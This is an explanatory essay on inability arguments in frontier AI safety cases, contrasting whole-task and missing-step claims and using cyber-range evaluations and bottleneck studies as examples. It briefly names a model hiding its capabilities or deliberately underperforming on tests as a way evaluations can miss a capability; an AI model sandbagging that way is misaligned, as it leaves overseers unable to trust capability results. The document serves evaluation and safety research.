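# Inability claims in AI safety cases: arguing by bottleneck step and type of actor

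## What an inability argument in a safety case claims

An inability argument is an argument that an AI model is safe to release because it lacks the capability to cause a given harm, even without safeguards. Developers have made such arguments mostly about the misuse of models for cyberattacks and for biological or chemical weapons. Their usual evidence is a test in which the model attempts a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for one, and fails. The strength of that evidence depends on who would be using the model.

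Suppose a harmful project has ten steps, and a person can do all but the tenth alone. A tester gives the whole project to a model, which goes wrong at the third step, never recovers, and scores zero. But the person needs help only with the tenth step, and could complete the project if the model is good at that step. The model would score zero whether or not it is, so the test cannot settle whether it helps this person.

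Software repair offers a harmless example of how a model can be poor at a whole task and very good at part of it. For *CyberGym-E2E*, Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) collected real flaws in open-source programs and asked AI agents to find each flaw, produce an input that crashes the program, and write a fix. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 completed the full sequence in 19.2% of 615 tasks. When it was given the crashing input and the crash log and only had to write the fix, it succeeded in 82.3%. Some of the gap came from a spending limit of $10 per task, which cut off more than half of the model's full runs; without the limit it completed 34.1%. The gap is smaller for newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 87.1% on the fix alone and 65.9% on the full sequence, on a larger set of 920 tasks. The study tested models working without people, so these figures don't measure how much a programmer would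 gain from using one.

An inability argument can make either of two claims. The whole-task claim is that the model cannot complete the harmful task from start to finish. The missing-step claim is that the model cannot supply any step that any plausible actor lacks, where an actor is a would-be attacker of some type. Only the missing-step claim rules out the model helping an actor who is stuck at one step. It concerns uplift, the gain in success, speed or scale that an actor gets from using the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) urges developers to measure this change in what a user can do, as well as what the model will output.

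### Safety cases and their vocabulary

Inability arguments usually appear inside safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four components: the scope within which the case holds, the objectives it must meet, the arguments and the evidence. Reviewers start by assuming the system is unsafe, so the developer has to show that it is safe enough. In the paper's sketch for an AI model, the objective is to keep the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million.

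The method comes from older industries. Britain's nuclear industry adopted it formally in 1965, and it spread as accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited the older practice of checking a design against fixed rules. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. Safety engineers also object to how the method is applied to AI. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI developers write the case at the end, based on testing that found nothing bad, whereas an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development. The inability argument is especially open to this objection because its main evidence is a record of failed attempts. A model that cannot help anybody do harm is still safe in that respect, however it was developed, but it is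 difficult to establish that a model truly cannot.

A *claim* is a statement that may be true or false, such as "this model is poor at finding vulnerabilities in software". *Evidence* is an observation that bears on a claim, such as the model's low score on a set of test problems. An *argument*, in the narrow sense, is the step that joins evidence to a claim, or lower claims to a higher one. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) relies mainly on two such steps. Decomposition breaks a broad claim into parts, and substitution replaces a claim that can't be tested directly with a similar one that can.

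Both steps depend on a *side-claim*, an assumption without which the step does not hold. The low score matters only if the test problems and conditions resemble real ones. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want side-claims strong enough that, together with the lower claims, they guarantee the higher claim. When a step goes through a list, such as a list of hazards or attackers, the side-claim has to be that the list omits nothing that matters. This completeness claim needs its own evidence, because an engineer who checks every item on the list can still be wrong about the system if an important item is missing.

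A *defeater* is a reason why a claim may fail despite its evidence. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish three kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as evidence that an amateur has already used the model to find a serious vulnerability. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as errors in how the graders scored the test. An undercutting defeater is a reason why the claim may not follow from the evidence, even if the evidence is sound. The person stuck at step ten is an undercutting defeater for any argument that moves from "the model failed the project" to "the model gives no dangerous help".

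### The standard inability argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments available to an AI developer into four types and illustrates them with a robber who might steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, just as an infant could not steal the diamond. In a control argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause one given the restrictions around it, like a robber in jail. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the system would not cause a catastrophe even though it could, like a robber who has given up stealing. In a deference argument, the developer relies on the judgment of a credible AI adviser, as the diamond's owner might rely on the head of a security firm.

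The first type of argument is easy to confuse with the others. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) puts two claims under one heading: that a system cannot cause serious harm however anyone modifies it, and that training makes the system refuse dangerous requests. But refusal is a safeguard that a user who can retrain the model may be able to remove, and an inability argument is about what the model can do after that.

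The standard inability argument begins with a red team, a group that thinks like an attacker. The red team lists strategies by which users, or the AI system itself, could bring about an unacceptable outcome if the system had no restrictions. Trying these strategies would be dangerous, so the team designs proxy tasks that are safe to run and that the system should be able to do if it could carry out the real strategies. In one example from Clymer and colleagues, terrorists ask a chatbot for complete instructions for a biological weapon, and the proxy task is to answer more than half of a set of related questions correctly.

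Next, the developer has to show that the system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, meaning further training on those tasks. Otherwise, a low score might only reflect a poor prompt or a system that hides what it can do. Clymer and colleagues regard supervised fine-tuning, in which the system learns from human demonstrations of the task, as the best available check. But the demonstrations may be too few, the training run may go wrong, or the system may be able to do the task in a way that no demonstrator used. The developer must therefore also argue that the fine-tuning would have brought out the capability if the system had it.

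The argument also must hold for as long as the system is in use. Systems can learn during deployment, users can modify a model whose weights are public, and better scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks) can raise its performance without retraining. Developers can respond by monitoring capabilities after release or by showing a margin of safety between what the system can do and what would be dangerous. The red team must also be roughly as good as real attackers at thinking up strategies, though Clymer and colleagues accept that it will always miss some.

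If all of this succeeds, the argument rules out the system executing the listed strategies. Whether it also rules out help with one step depends on how finely the red team divided the strategies and on what the proxy tasks measure. In the weapons example, the imagined user asks for everything at once, but a person who lacked a single step would ask for much less. The margin of safety raises a related problem. Clymer and colleagues suggest gauging it by the system's performance on component tasks and on easier versions of the full task, so success on a component counts as a sign that danger is getting closer. But a system that succeeds on a component is already dangerous in the hands of someone who lacks only that component.

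Researchers widely agree that inability arguments suit weaker systems best. Clymer and colleagues consider capability tests potentially strong evidence but poorly suited to more powerful AI, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, a summary from the British government body that helped write the Goemans template, adds that confidence in the argument should fall as test results approach the danger thresholds. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) go further in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, where they expect that inability arguments will likely stop being viable for the most capable systems.

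### The cyber template, from top to bottom

Goemans and colleagues worked out the standard argument in detail for offensive hacking. Their top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They divide it into a claim about conventional attacks, which use known techniques, and a claim about novel ones. Since nobody can test a system on attacks that nobody has imagined, the second claim depends on monitoring after release and on the developer's readiness to take the system offline. Feakins and colleagues criticise the second claim for resting directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. It also seems closer to a control claim than an inability claim, because switching a system off is something the developer does to it.

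The conventional branch leads down to *risk models*, each of which combines an actor, a method of harm and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the system to discover and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure, such as energy or water supply. Developers need to test at least the "easiest" risk models, which require the least sophisticated capabilities. The reasoning is that a system that cannot enable these is unlikely to enable anything harder.

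The template moves from the risk model to proxy tasks, which are two sets of "capture the flag" exercises where the solver must break into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string. One set tests discovering vulnerabilities and the other tests exploiting them. The next level is the evaluation setting, in which the system may work alone, work with a human overseer who gives hints, or help human volunteers attempt the tasks. The bottom level is a result, for instance that the system did not score above the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" on the discovery exercises. Each level has its own side-claims, and Goemans and colleagues support some of them better than others.

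| Level | What the developer claims | Side-claim | Support in the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim | No unacceptable cyber risk | Conventional and novel attacks cover all attacks | None; true by definition |
| Risk model | The system cannot uplift this actor by this method against this target | The chosen risk models are the right ones | Outside risk modelling and external validation |
| Proxy task | The system stays below the threshold on both sets of exercises | No aspect of the tasks matters except their content and thresholds | None; an assumption |
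| Evaluation setting | The system stays below the threshold in each chosen setting | The chosen settings are enough | Expert input |
| Result | The system scored no higher than the apprentice baseline | Weak effort by testers and deliberate underperformance are the only important ways to miss a capability | None; an assumption |

The template is more specific than a bare whole-task claim because it names an actor and uses separate tests for discovery and exploitation. Goemans and colleagues define uplift as raising an actor to the equivalent of a higher tier. Their technical non-expert is someone like a data analyst, with a budget of up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The next tier up, the apprentice, has one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience. "Cannot uplift" therefore means that the system cannot raise the analyst's performance to the apprentice's level or beyond.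 If an analyst's chance of success doubles but still falls short of an apprentice's, the analyst has received no uplift under this definition. A board member who reads only the upper claims could easily take "uplift" to mean any help at all. The 2025 paper on confidence lists this kind of shift, in which "uplift" means one thing high in the argument and another lower down, among the faults that reviewers should look for.

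A second weakness, which Goemans and colleagues list as a defeater, is that scores added up within or between sets of exercises may not reflect the full range of what a system can do in the real world. An average can hide a single strong skill, which may be all that some actor needs.

Goemans and colleagues name two larger gaps themselves. One is that they treat every claim as true or false, although a developer will believe some claims much more firmly than others. They suggest assigning each claim a probability and carrying these probabilities up through the argument. This matters because small doubts about many claims can add up to a large doubt about the top one.

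The other gap is completeness, which they call perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases. The questions are whether the developers have found all the relevant risk models and how many evaluation settings are enough. As the table shows, several of the side-claims that would answer such questions have no supporting evidence. The one at the top needs none, since every attack is either conventional or novel, but the assumptions about proxy tasks and missed capabilities could be false. The choice of actors has some support from outside experts. However, each of the seven tiers, which run from a novice with no technical skill to a well-resourced state, describes a general level of ability, so none fits a person who is expert at everything except one step.

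## How the claim changes when it covers missing steps instead of the whole task

Attackers rarely start from nothing. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the distance to a harmful outcome as a ladder. A state, a criminal group or a trained expert already has some of the rungs, such as money, skill, staff or access, and an AI model may add some of the missing ones. An example small enough to check by hand helps show how this affects an inability argument.

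A hypothetical project has five required steps, A to E. Actor X can do every step except C, Actor Y can do every step except B and D, and Actor Z can do only E. A step-by-actor table shows this with a row for each step and a column for each actor.

| Step | Actor X | Actor Y | Actor Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | can do | can do | lacks |
| B | can do | lacks | lacks |
| C | lacks | can do | lacks |
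| D | can do | lacks | lacks |
| E | can do | can do | can do |

Seven of the fifteen cells contain "lacks". The model might supply the missing step in each of these cells, so a developer who makes the missing-step claim needs evidence that it cannot do so for that actor. A model supplies a step if it raises the actor's chance of completing that step from its level without the model to above a stated threshold. The other eight cells need no such evidence, provided the actor can do the step unaided.

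X and Y could finish the project together without any model, because Y can do C and X can do the rest. The example therefore assumes they never cooperate. If they did, they would count as a fourth actor with no missing steps.

### Three claims, from weakest to strongest

Write L(a) for the set of steps that actor a lacks, so that L(X) = {C}, L(Y) = {B, D} and L(Z) = {A, B, C, D}. Write S(a) for the set of steps that the model can supply to actor a, and M for the set of steps that the model can do by itself. Assume for now that anyone who can do all five steps can also fit them together. A developer might then make any of these claims:

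- **Whole-task claim:** the model cannot complete the project from start to finish. In symbols, M ≠ {A, B, C, D, E}.
- **Gap-closing claim:** the model cannot supply all the steps that any one actor lacks. For every actor a, L(a) ⊈ S(a).
- **Missing-step claim:** the model cannot supply any step that any actor lacks. For every actor a, L(a) ∩ S(a) = ∅.

These claims need different amounts of evidence. The whole-task claim is proved if the model cannot do any one of the five steps. The gap-closing claim needs one such step for each actor. For example, if the model cannot supply step C to actors X or Z, or step B to actor Y, none of the three can complete the task. The missing-step claim needs a negative result in all seven cells, because a positive result in any of them refutes it.

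The next table shows which claims hold for various models, under the simplifying assumption that a model can supply anyone with exactly the steps it can do alone.

| Steps the model can do and supply | Whole-task claim | Gap-closing claim | Missing-step claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | true | true | true |
| E | true | true | true |
| B | true | true | false |
| C | true | false | false |
| B and D | true | false | false |
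| A, B, C and D | true | false | false |
| All five | false | false | false |

The model that can do everything except E is the most worrying case, because the whole-task claim is true of it, yet all three actors can complete the project with its help. If E is manual work, a chatbot will never do it alone, so the whole-task claim will stay true however good the chatbot becomes at A to D. CSIS gives a real example of such a step. A model may explain uranium enrichment, but it cannot supply centrifuges, which is a serious obstacle for a novice but not for a state that already has them.

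A model that can supply only B satisfies the gap-closing claim but violates the missing-step claim. Some published results in biology look similar. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, in which models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage task. Together, these results suggest that models could help novices write a plan well before they could help them complete the whole project. Whether that help counts as supplying the planning step depends on where the developer sets the threshold.

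### Why the missing-step claim implies the other two

The missing-step claim implies the gap-closing claim, and the gap-closing claim implies the whole-task claim. Each implication depends on an assumption that can be false.

If the missing-step claim is true, every actor lacks at least one step that the model cannot supply. The model therefore cannot supply any actor with everything that actor lacks, so the gap-closing claim is also true.

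This half assumes that every actor lacks something. For an actor who lacks nothing, the missing-step claim is trivially true because there is no missing step to supply, but the gap-closing claim is false because there is no gap left to close. Developers can reasonably leave such people out of the table, since they could do the harm without the model. But a model might still help them do it faster or on a larger scale, and none of the three claims rules that out.

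For the other half, suppose the whole-task claim is false, so the model can do all five steps alone. If it can also supply actors with whatever it can do alone, it can supply each actor with everything that actor lacks, and the gap-closing claim is false too. So if the gap-closing claim is true, the whole-task claim is also true.

This assumes that a model that can do a step alone can also supply it to an actor. That seems right in most cases, but an actor might not know what to ask for, be able to afford a long run, or be able to tell a working result from a plausible wrong one. The converse, that a model can supply only the steps it can do alone, is less plausible. For instance, a model can sometimes talk someone through manual work that it cannot do itself. Testing the model by itself can therefore miss help that a person would get from it.

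If the gap-closing claim is true, none of the three actors can finish, but the stricter missing-step claim is more likely to stay true when circumstances change. Suppose a model can supply B and nothing else. Y still lacks D, and the gap-closing claim is true. If Y then learns D from a course, or hires someone who can do it, the claim becomes false even though the model has not changed. Or suppose another company releases a model that can supply D and nothing else. Each company can truthfully say that its own model closes nobody's gap, yet Y can finish the project by using both. Combining two models that satisfy the missing-step claim does not create this problem unless each provides part of the help needed for a single step.

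But the missing-step claim is very easy to refute. A model that supplies step A to actor Z refutes it, although Z still lacks three other steps and may never get any further. If a model is useful in a field at all, someone probably lacks a step that it can supply. A developer who can't make the missing-step claim might sensibly fall back on the gap-closing claim, but should say so and explain why the actors won't fill the remaining gaps in some other way.

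### The table as a fault tree

A standard tool in safety engineering for this kind of problem is the fault tree, a diagram of how smaller events can combine to cause an unwanted event at the top. Any one of the smaller events is enough under an OR gate, while all of them must happen under an AND gate. A *cut set* is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, and it is *minimal* if no event in it is unnecessary.

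In a power station the basic events might be a pump breaking or a valve sticking. In the example, each basic event is the model supplying one step, and the top event is that somebody completes the project with the model's help. Each actor's set of missing steps is then a cut set, because that actor can finish if the model fills all of it. An AND gate joins the steps within each set, and an OR gate joins the actors:

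C or (B and D) or (A and B and C and D)

The last part, for Z, is redundant because a model that supplies A, B, C and D has already supplied C, which is all X needs. The expression simplifies to "C or (B and D)", so the minimal cut sets are {C} and {B, D}.

In this tree, the whole-task claim is the gap-closing claim for an imaginary actor who lacks all five steps and can only type a request. A developer who tests only the whole task is testing only for this actor, who can never be the first to succeed because the steps they lack include every step that any other actor lacks.

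Goemans and colleagues advise testing the "easiest" risk models and inferring the rest. That inference is safe when one actor's missing steps include all of another's. X is easier to help than Z, because Z needs everything that X needs and more. But we cannot rank X and Y by counting steps, because C might be far harder to supply than B and D together. The least skilled actor is also not necessarily the easiest to help finish the task, though their template covers only whether the system raises a technical non-expert by one tier.

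Removing Z from the table is safe for the gap-closing claim if the model can supply C to X whenever it can supply C to Z, which is likely but not certain if X is more skilled. It isn't safe for the missing-step claim, because only Z lacks A, and without Z nobody would test whether the model can supply A. A fault tree of this kind also shows only whether an outcome is possible, not how often it would happen. If there are ten people like X and a million like Z, a model that can help both is much more dangerous than one that can help only X.

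Fault trees can also include probabilities. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) treat a cyberattack as an AND gate and calculate its chance of success by multiplying the chances that each phase succeeds, given that the earlier phases did. They treat getting into a network as an OR gate, because an intruder might use either a deceptive email or a software flaw. If these routes succeed independently with probabilities p and q, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). Similarly, if there are two ways to do step C in the table, a developer has to show that the model can supply neither. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore correlations between phases and do not make the probability of each phase depend on the attacker's tier of skill. A step-by-actor table has separate columns for different actors because that dependence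 on skill can matter a great deal.

### Joining the steps together

So far we have assumed that anyone who can do all five steps in the example can finish the project. In practice, the output of B may not be in the form that C requires, or a mistake in A may not show up until D. Somebody also has to keep track of the plan. This work is better treated as a separate required step, J, with its own row in the table.

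All three actors in the example can do J, so, as with E, a model's inability to do it protects no one. A model might be excellent at every separate step but lose track of the full project. The whole-task claim would then be true, but X would get just as much help with C. But some real actors cannot do J. If someone has the individual skills but cannot organise a long project, a model that plans and keeps track of the work supplies a missing step.

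### A simulated attack with 32 steps

The AI Security Institute (AISI) built "The Last Ones", a test that illustrates these distinctions by simulating an attack on a company network. Folkerts and colleagues used it in a 2026 evaluation of AI agents. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and would take a human about 20 hours. A model usually gets up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text it reads and writes) per attempt.

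In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which completed 16 steps on average. Anterola and colleagues report that it never completed every step in 10 attempts. Two months later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version finished in 6 of 10, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May. By August the leading models could complete the test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, reported that four closed models had completed it. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, then completed it once.

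| Model | Average steps out of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.7, with 10 million tokens | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested (April 2026) | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Most capable US models (by August 2026) | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Opus 4.6's zero completions support the whole-task claim for that model on that network at that budget. They provide very little evidence about the later steps, because the steps form a sequence and a run that stops at step 16 doesn't test steps 17 to 32.

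Consider three imaginary models that could each have produced a record like this:

- A *steady* model has a 95% chance of success at every step. It would complete about 15 steps on average and finish 19% of its runs, and it would still score zero in 10 attempts about 12% of the time.
- A *blocked* model always completes the first 16 steps and always fails at step 17, but would be excellent at the 15 steps after that.
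- A *half-trained* model is identical up to step 17, and is hopeless at everything after it.

A person who lacks only step 25 would get a lot of help from the steady model or the blocked model, and none from the half-trained one. But the blocked and half-trained models would produce identical results in every run that starts at the first step. The arithmetic for the steady model is simplified because it assumes one independent try at each step, while real agents often go back and try again.

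A stall can also reflect a weakness at J. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) points out that progress along the chain does not show whether a model lacks the skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan. GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels of AISI's short tasks, which test separate cyber skills. On The Last Ones, it followed a similar course to Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. That would make sense if GLM-5.2 were worse at long projects than at individual skills, but AISI regards this comparison as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges like this. Some runs might also have gone further with a larger budget, since AISI found that performance was still improving at the 100-million-token limit.

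AISI had the same problem of untested steps with another simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but the model got stuck in the sections on ordinary office computing, so AISI cautioned that the failure did not necessarily mean it was bad at attacking operational technology. In May, AISI reported that the newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer version was also stronger at The Last Ones, so it remains unclear whether the earlier one could already have done the later steps of Cooling Tower.

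Full completion is still an attractive policy threshold because it is easy to measure and hard to dispute. Anterola and colleagues propose that a model should trigger stronger safeguards once its completion rate on The Last Ones is distinguishable from zero, meaning that the lower end of an exact confidence interval is above zero. This test is meant to keep the result from depending on one lucky run, but with the interval they specify, a single success always puts the lower end above zero. Kimi K3 would meet the threshold and Opus 4.6 would not, although their averages differ by one step. The two models might be about equally useful to an attacker who needs help only with an early step. Anterola and colleagues partly address this problem by proposing a separate threshold for finding and exploiting software flaws.

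### Tests that start at each step

To find out whether a model can supply a late step, testers have to start the test at that step. For X, they would complete A and B themselves, give the model the results, and ask it to do C. On a simulated network, they would set up the machines to match their state after step 24, give the model whatever an attacker would have obtained by then, and ask it to do step 25. They would repeat this for every step that some actor lacks.

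The computing cost is modest. AISI put the price of a full 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for Opus 4.6, so ten runs from each of the 32 starting points would cost at most about $27,000. Preparing 32 realistic starting points would probably cost more.

Some tests already begin partway through a task. One example is the software-repair study that gave Claude Opus 4.5 the crashing input and asked only for the fix. Another is ExploitBench, which gives a model one of 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 never reached the most severe outcome, running any code the attacker chooses, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. ExploitBench records each milestone separately, so evaluators can see which stages a model can manage even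 when its overall score is low.

Starting the test partway through has its own weaknesses. The testers' version of A and B may be tidier than anything X would produce, so the model might do better in the test than with X. On the other hand, X could answer the model's questions and reject its bad suggestions, so the model might do better with X than alone. A test that covers only C does not measure J. Runs from the start are still necessary for actors who cannot join the steps themselves.

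A test's starting point can also be too late. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every run they completed. AISI had planted no route into the network, and it had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, as an inability argument requires. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. But Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that a configuration error let the models reach protected internal services without first compromising the machines on the outside.

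The results are therefore strong evidence that these models can do the later parts of such an attack, but much weaker evidence that they can get in. An attacker who already has a foothold needs help only with the later parts. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so applying the results to that attacker assumes that a model can help a person do what it can do alone. The Last Ones is designed to begin after the attacker has gained access, so no score on it can settle whether a model would help someone who lacks only a way in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the next version of Zero Energy will separately test attacks that start outside the network and attacks that start from a foothold inside it.

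## Showing which steps are bottlenecks and that none is left out

Starting a test at each step requires a list of steps. The five-step example came with one, but for a real attack the developer has to write it. The developer also has to show that the listed steps are the ones that stop people, and that no other step or route matters. Either claim can be false even if every test result is sound.

Omitting a step weakens some arguments more than others. Suppose a developer shows that a model cannot supply step C to Actor X, and the project then turns out to need a sixth step, F. X still cannot finish, so the gap-closing claim holds for X. The missing-step claim may not hold, because nobody tested whether the model can supply F to an actor who lacks it. Omitting a route is more serious, because both claims are false if the model can help X finish by a route that avoids C.

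### Google DeepMind's search for costly stages

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, tried to locate the bottlenecks in cyberattacks from evidence. Working at Google DeepMind, they began with more than 12,000 real cases in which attackers tried to use AI, along with records of past breaches. From these they chose seven typical attack chains:

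- phishing, which deceives people into giving access
- malware
- denial of service, which floods a system with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws that the software's maker does not know about
- cross-site scripting, which plants code in web pages that other people visit

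They divided attacks into the seven phases of a standard model from the defence company Lockheed Martin, which runs from reconnaissance to the attacker's final actions.

To find the costly phases, Rodriguez and colleagues listed candidates using timelines of real breaches from the security firm Mandiant. Ten offensive security experts at Google then considered 13 damaging attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds, and estimated the working days and expenses that a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat each phase without AI. The researchers converted the days into dollars and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost. The counts below appear to be the number of attacks in which each phase reached 10%.

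| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck, out of 13 | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation (preparing the malicious code) | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |

Installation was a bottleneck in two attacks, even though it looks negligible on average. A single attack can also distort an average. Including SolarWinds raises the average cost of actions on objectives from $16,500 to $525,000. A sample of only 13 attacks is too small to justify dropping any phase from the list.

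This method helps defenders decide where to spend money, but cost to a Google expert is a poor guide to what an attacker lacks. It fills in only the expert's column of a step-by-actor table. A phase that takes the expert an afternoon might stop a novice, and a state might be able to afford the most expensive phase. The experts also estimated the cost of attacks that had mostly succeeded, so their estimates leave out people who gave up partway, who are the ones a bottleneck stops.

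Another problem with the 10% mark is that whether a phase reaches it depends on how many phases there are. Splitting weaponisation into four equal parts would leave each with about 9% of the cost, so none would count as a bottleneck, although the work would be just as hard.

The last stage of the method is to test the model on the bottleneck steps. Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 unpublished capture-the-flag exercises from the company Pattern Labs, and an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of them. That result is now out of date, since newer models have broken into AISI's hardest simulated network. But Gemini's scores varied widely by skill. It succeeded in 40% of attempts at operational security, which includes avoiding detection, and in about 6% at exploiting vulnerabilities. For an attacker who lacked only the ability to stay hidden, the 40% would have been the relevant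 figure.

Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that cyber evaluations often overlook evasion, and the industry's own list of recommended tests may still do so. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, acknowledges in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that a critical bottleneck can occur at any stage of an attack. It recommends testing five tasks: planning an attack, discovering a zero-day flaw, developing complex malware, gaining greater privileges within a system, and attacking a hardened target autonomously. It does not list avoiding detection separately.

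### What counts as a step

The nonprofit SaferAI includes a step in its models of cyberattacks only if failing at that step would defeat the whole attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine of these models. Their steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how attackers behave, which lists 14 tactics, or attackers' goals, such as getting into a network.

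This rule is a good starting point because a missing-step claim also concerns required steps. But the SaferAI models are designed to estimate total harm, and some of their simplifications would remove rows that a step-by-actor table needs. For example, they sometimes set the success rate of reconnaissance to 100%, on the grounds that an attack cannot begin without it. Attackers who cannot do reconnaissance then appear only as a lower number of attempts. A step-by-actor table should list reconnaissance as a step these attackers cannot do, because an AI model that supplies it could get their attack started.

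The rule also leaves out tactics that help an attacker without being essential, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge. An AI model that is good at one of these tactics could still make the attack more likely to succeed. A developer could deal with this by pairing each tactic with the required step it makes easier, and letting the model help with both when testing that step.

### Steps with more than one route

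There are often several techniques for achieving a tactic. The SaferAI models combine them in three ways:

- **AND:** the attacker must succeed at all of the techniques.
- **OR:** any one technique is enough, and the attacker can try all of them in the same attack.
- **CHOICE:** any one technique is enough, but the attacker can try only one.

If the intruder's two routes, a deceptive email and a software flaw, each work 20% of the time and are independent, the chance of passing this stage under OR is 0.2 + 0.2 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.36. Adding the second route therefore raises the chance from 20% to 36%.

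Suppose a model raises the success rate of each route to 40%, and the developer's threshold for supplying a step is 50%. A developer who tests the routes separately will find that neither reaches the threshold. But the chance that at least one works is 0.4 + 0.4 − (0.4 × 0.4) = 64%, so the model does supply the step. Under CHOICE, the attacker's chance would be only 40%, so the model would not supply it. If the attacker needed both routes to work, the chance would be 16%.

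The threshold should therefore apply to the whole stage, after combining the routes. The developer also needs evidence that the routes combine in the way it assumes. If an attacker can come back next week with a different method, the routes form an OR, even if each attempt looks like a CHOICE. But a well-defended target might resist both routes for the same reason, in which case they are not independent and 64% is too high.

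### How finely to divide the steps

A claim about a single step can have the same weakness as a claim about the whole task. Suppose "write malware" is one step in the table, and an actor can do all of it except hide the malware from antivirus software. A model that is good at hiding malware but cannot write a complete program would fail a test of the whole step, yet it would provide the one skill this actor lacks.

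The obvious remedy is to divide the row, but this quickly adds a lot of work. A table with 14 tactics and five actors has 70 cells, and dividing each tactic into four techniques raises that to 280. Expert estimates are also slow to collect. For a single ransomware model, Murray and colleagues needed 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons, and at least two rounds of this took weeks or months.

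More detail can also make the analysis less accurate. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues point out that an expert can often use past outcomes to judge whether a state would get into a network, whatever methods the attackers used. If the question covers only three specific methods, the answer will miss a fourth. Experts who estimate small parts separately may also imagine different attacks, so their combined estimates describe no attack that could happen.

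*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a workshop of 22 experts were similarly sceptical that the available data justify very detailed models, which can give a false sense of accuracy. Going from five parameters to ten raises the number of pairs that might be correlated from 10 to 45, and most current models assume that there are no correlations.

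Murray and colleagues generally stop dividing a step when an expert can estimate each part and the parts capture every distinct way that AI could help. For a missing-step claim, a more direct test is whether some plausible actor can do one part of a step but not another. If so, the step should be divided. Once every actor can do either all of a step or none of it, further division is less useful. It might reveal a small part that the model can supply, but no actor on the list lacks only that part.

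A developer therefore cannot finish the list of steps before knowing who the actors are. Some broad rows are also worth keeping and testing as a whole, with the tester free to use any method, because they can catch techniques that nobody thought to list.

### What the list might leave out

There is no agreed way to tell when a list is complete. Jackson and colleagues note that there are no objective criteria for deciding when a set of scenarios is sufficient, and that coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, which has well-established catalogues. Many risk models may therefore give only a lower bound on the risk, but a safety argument needs an upper bound.

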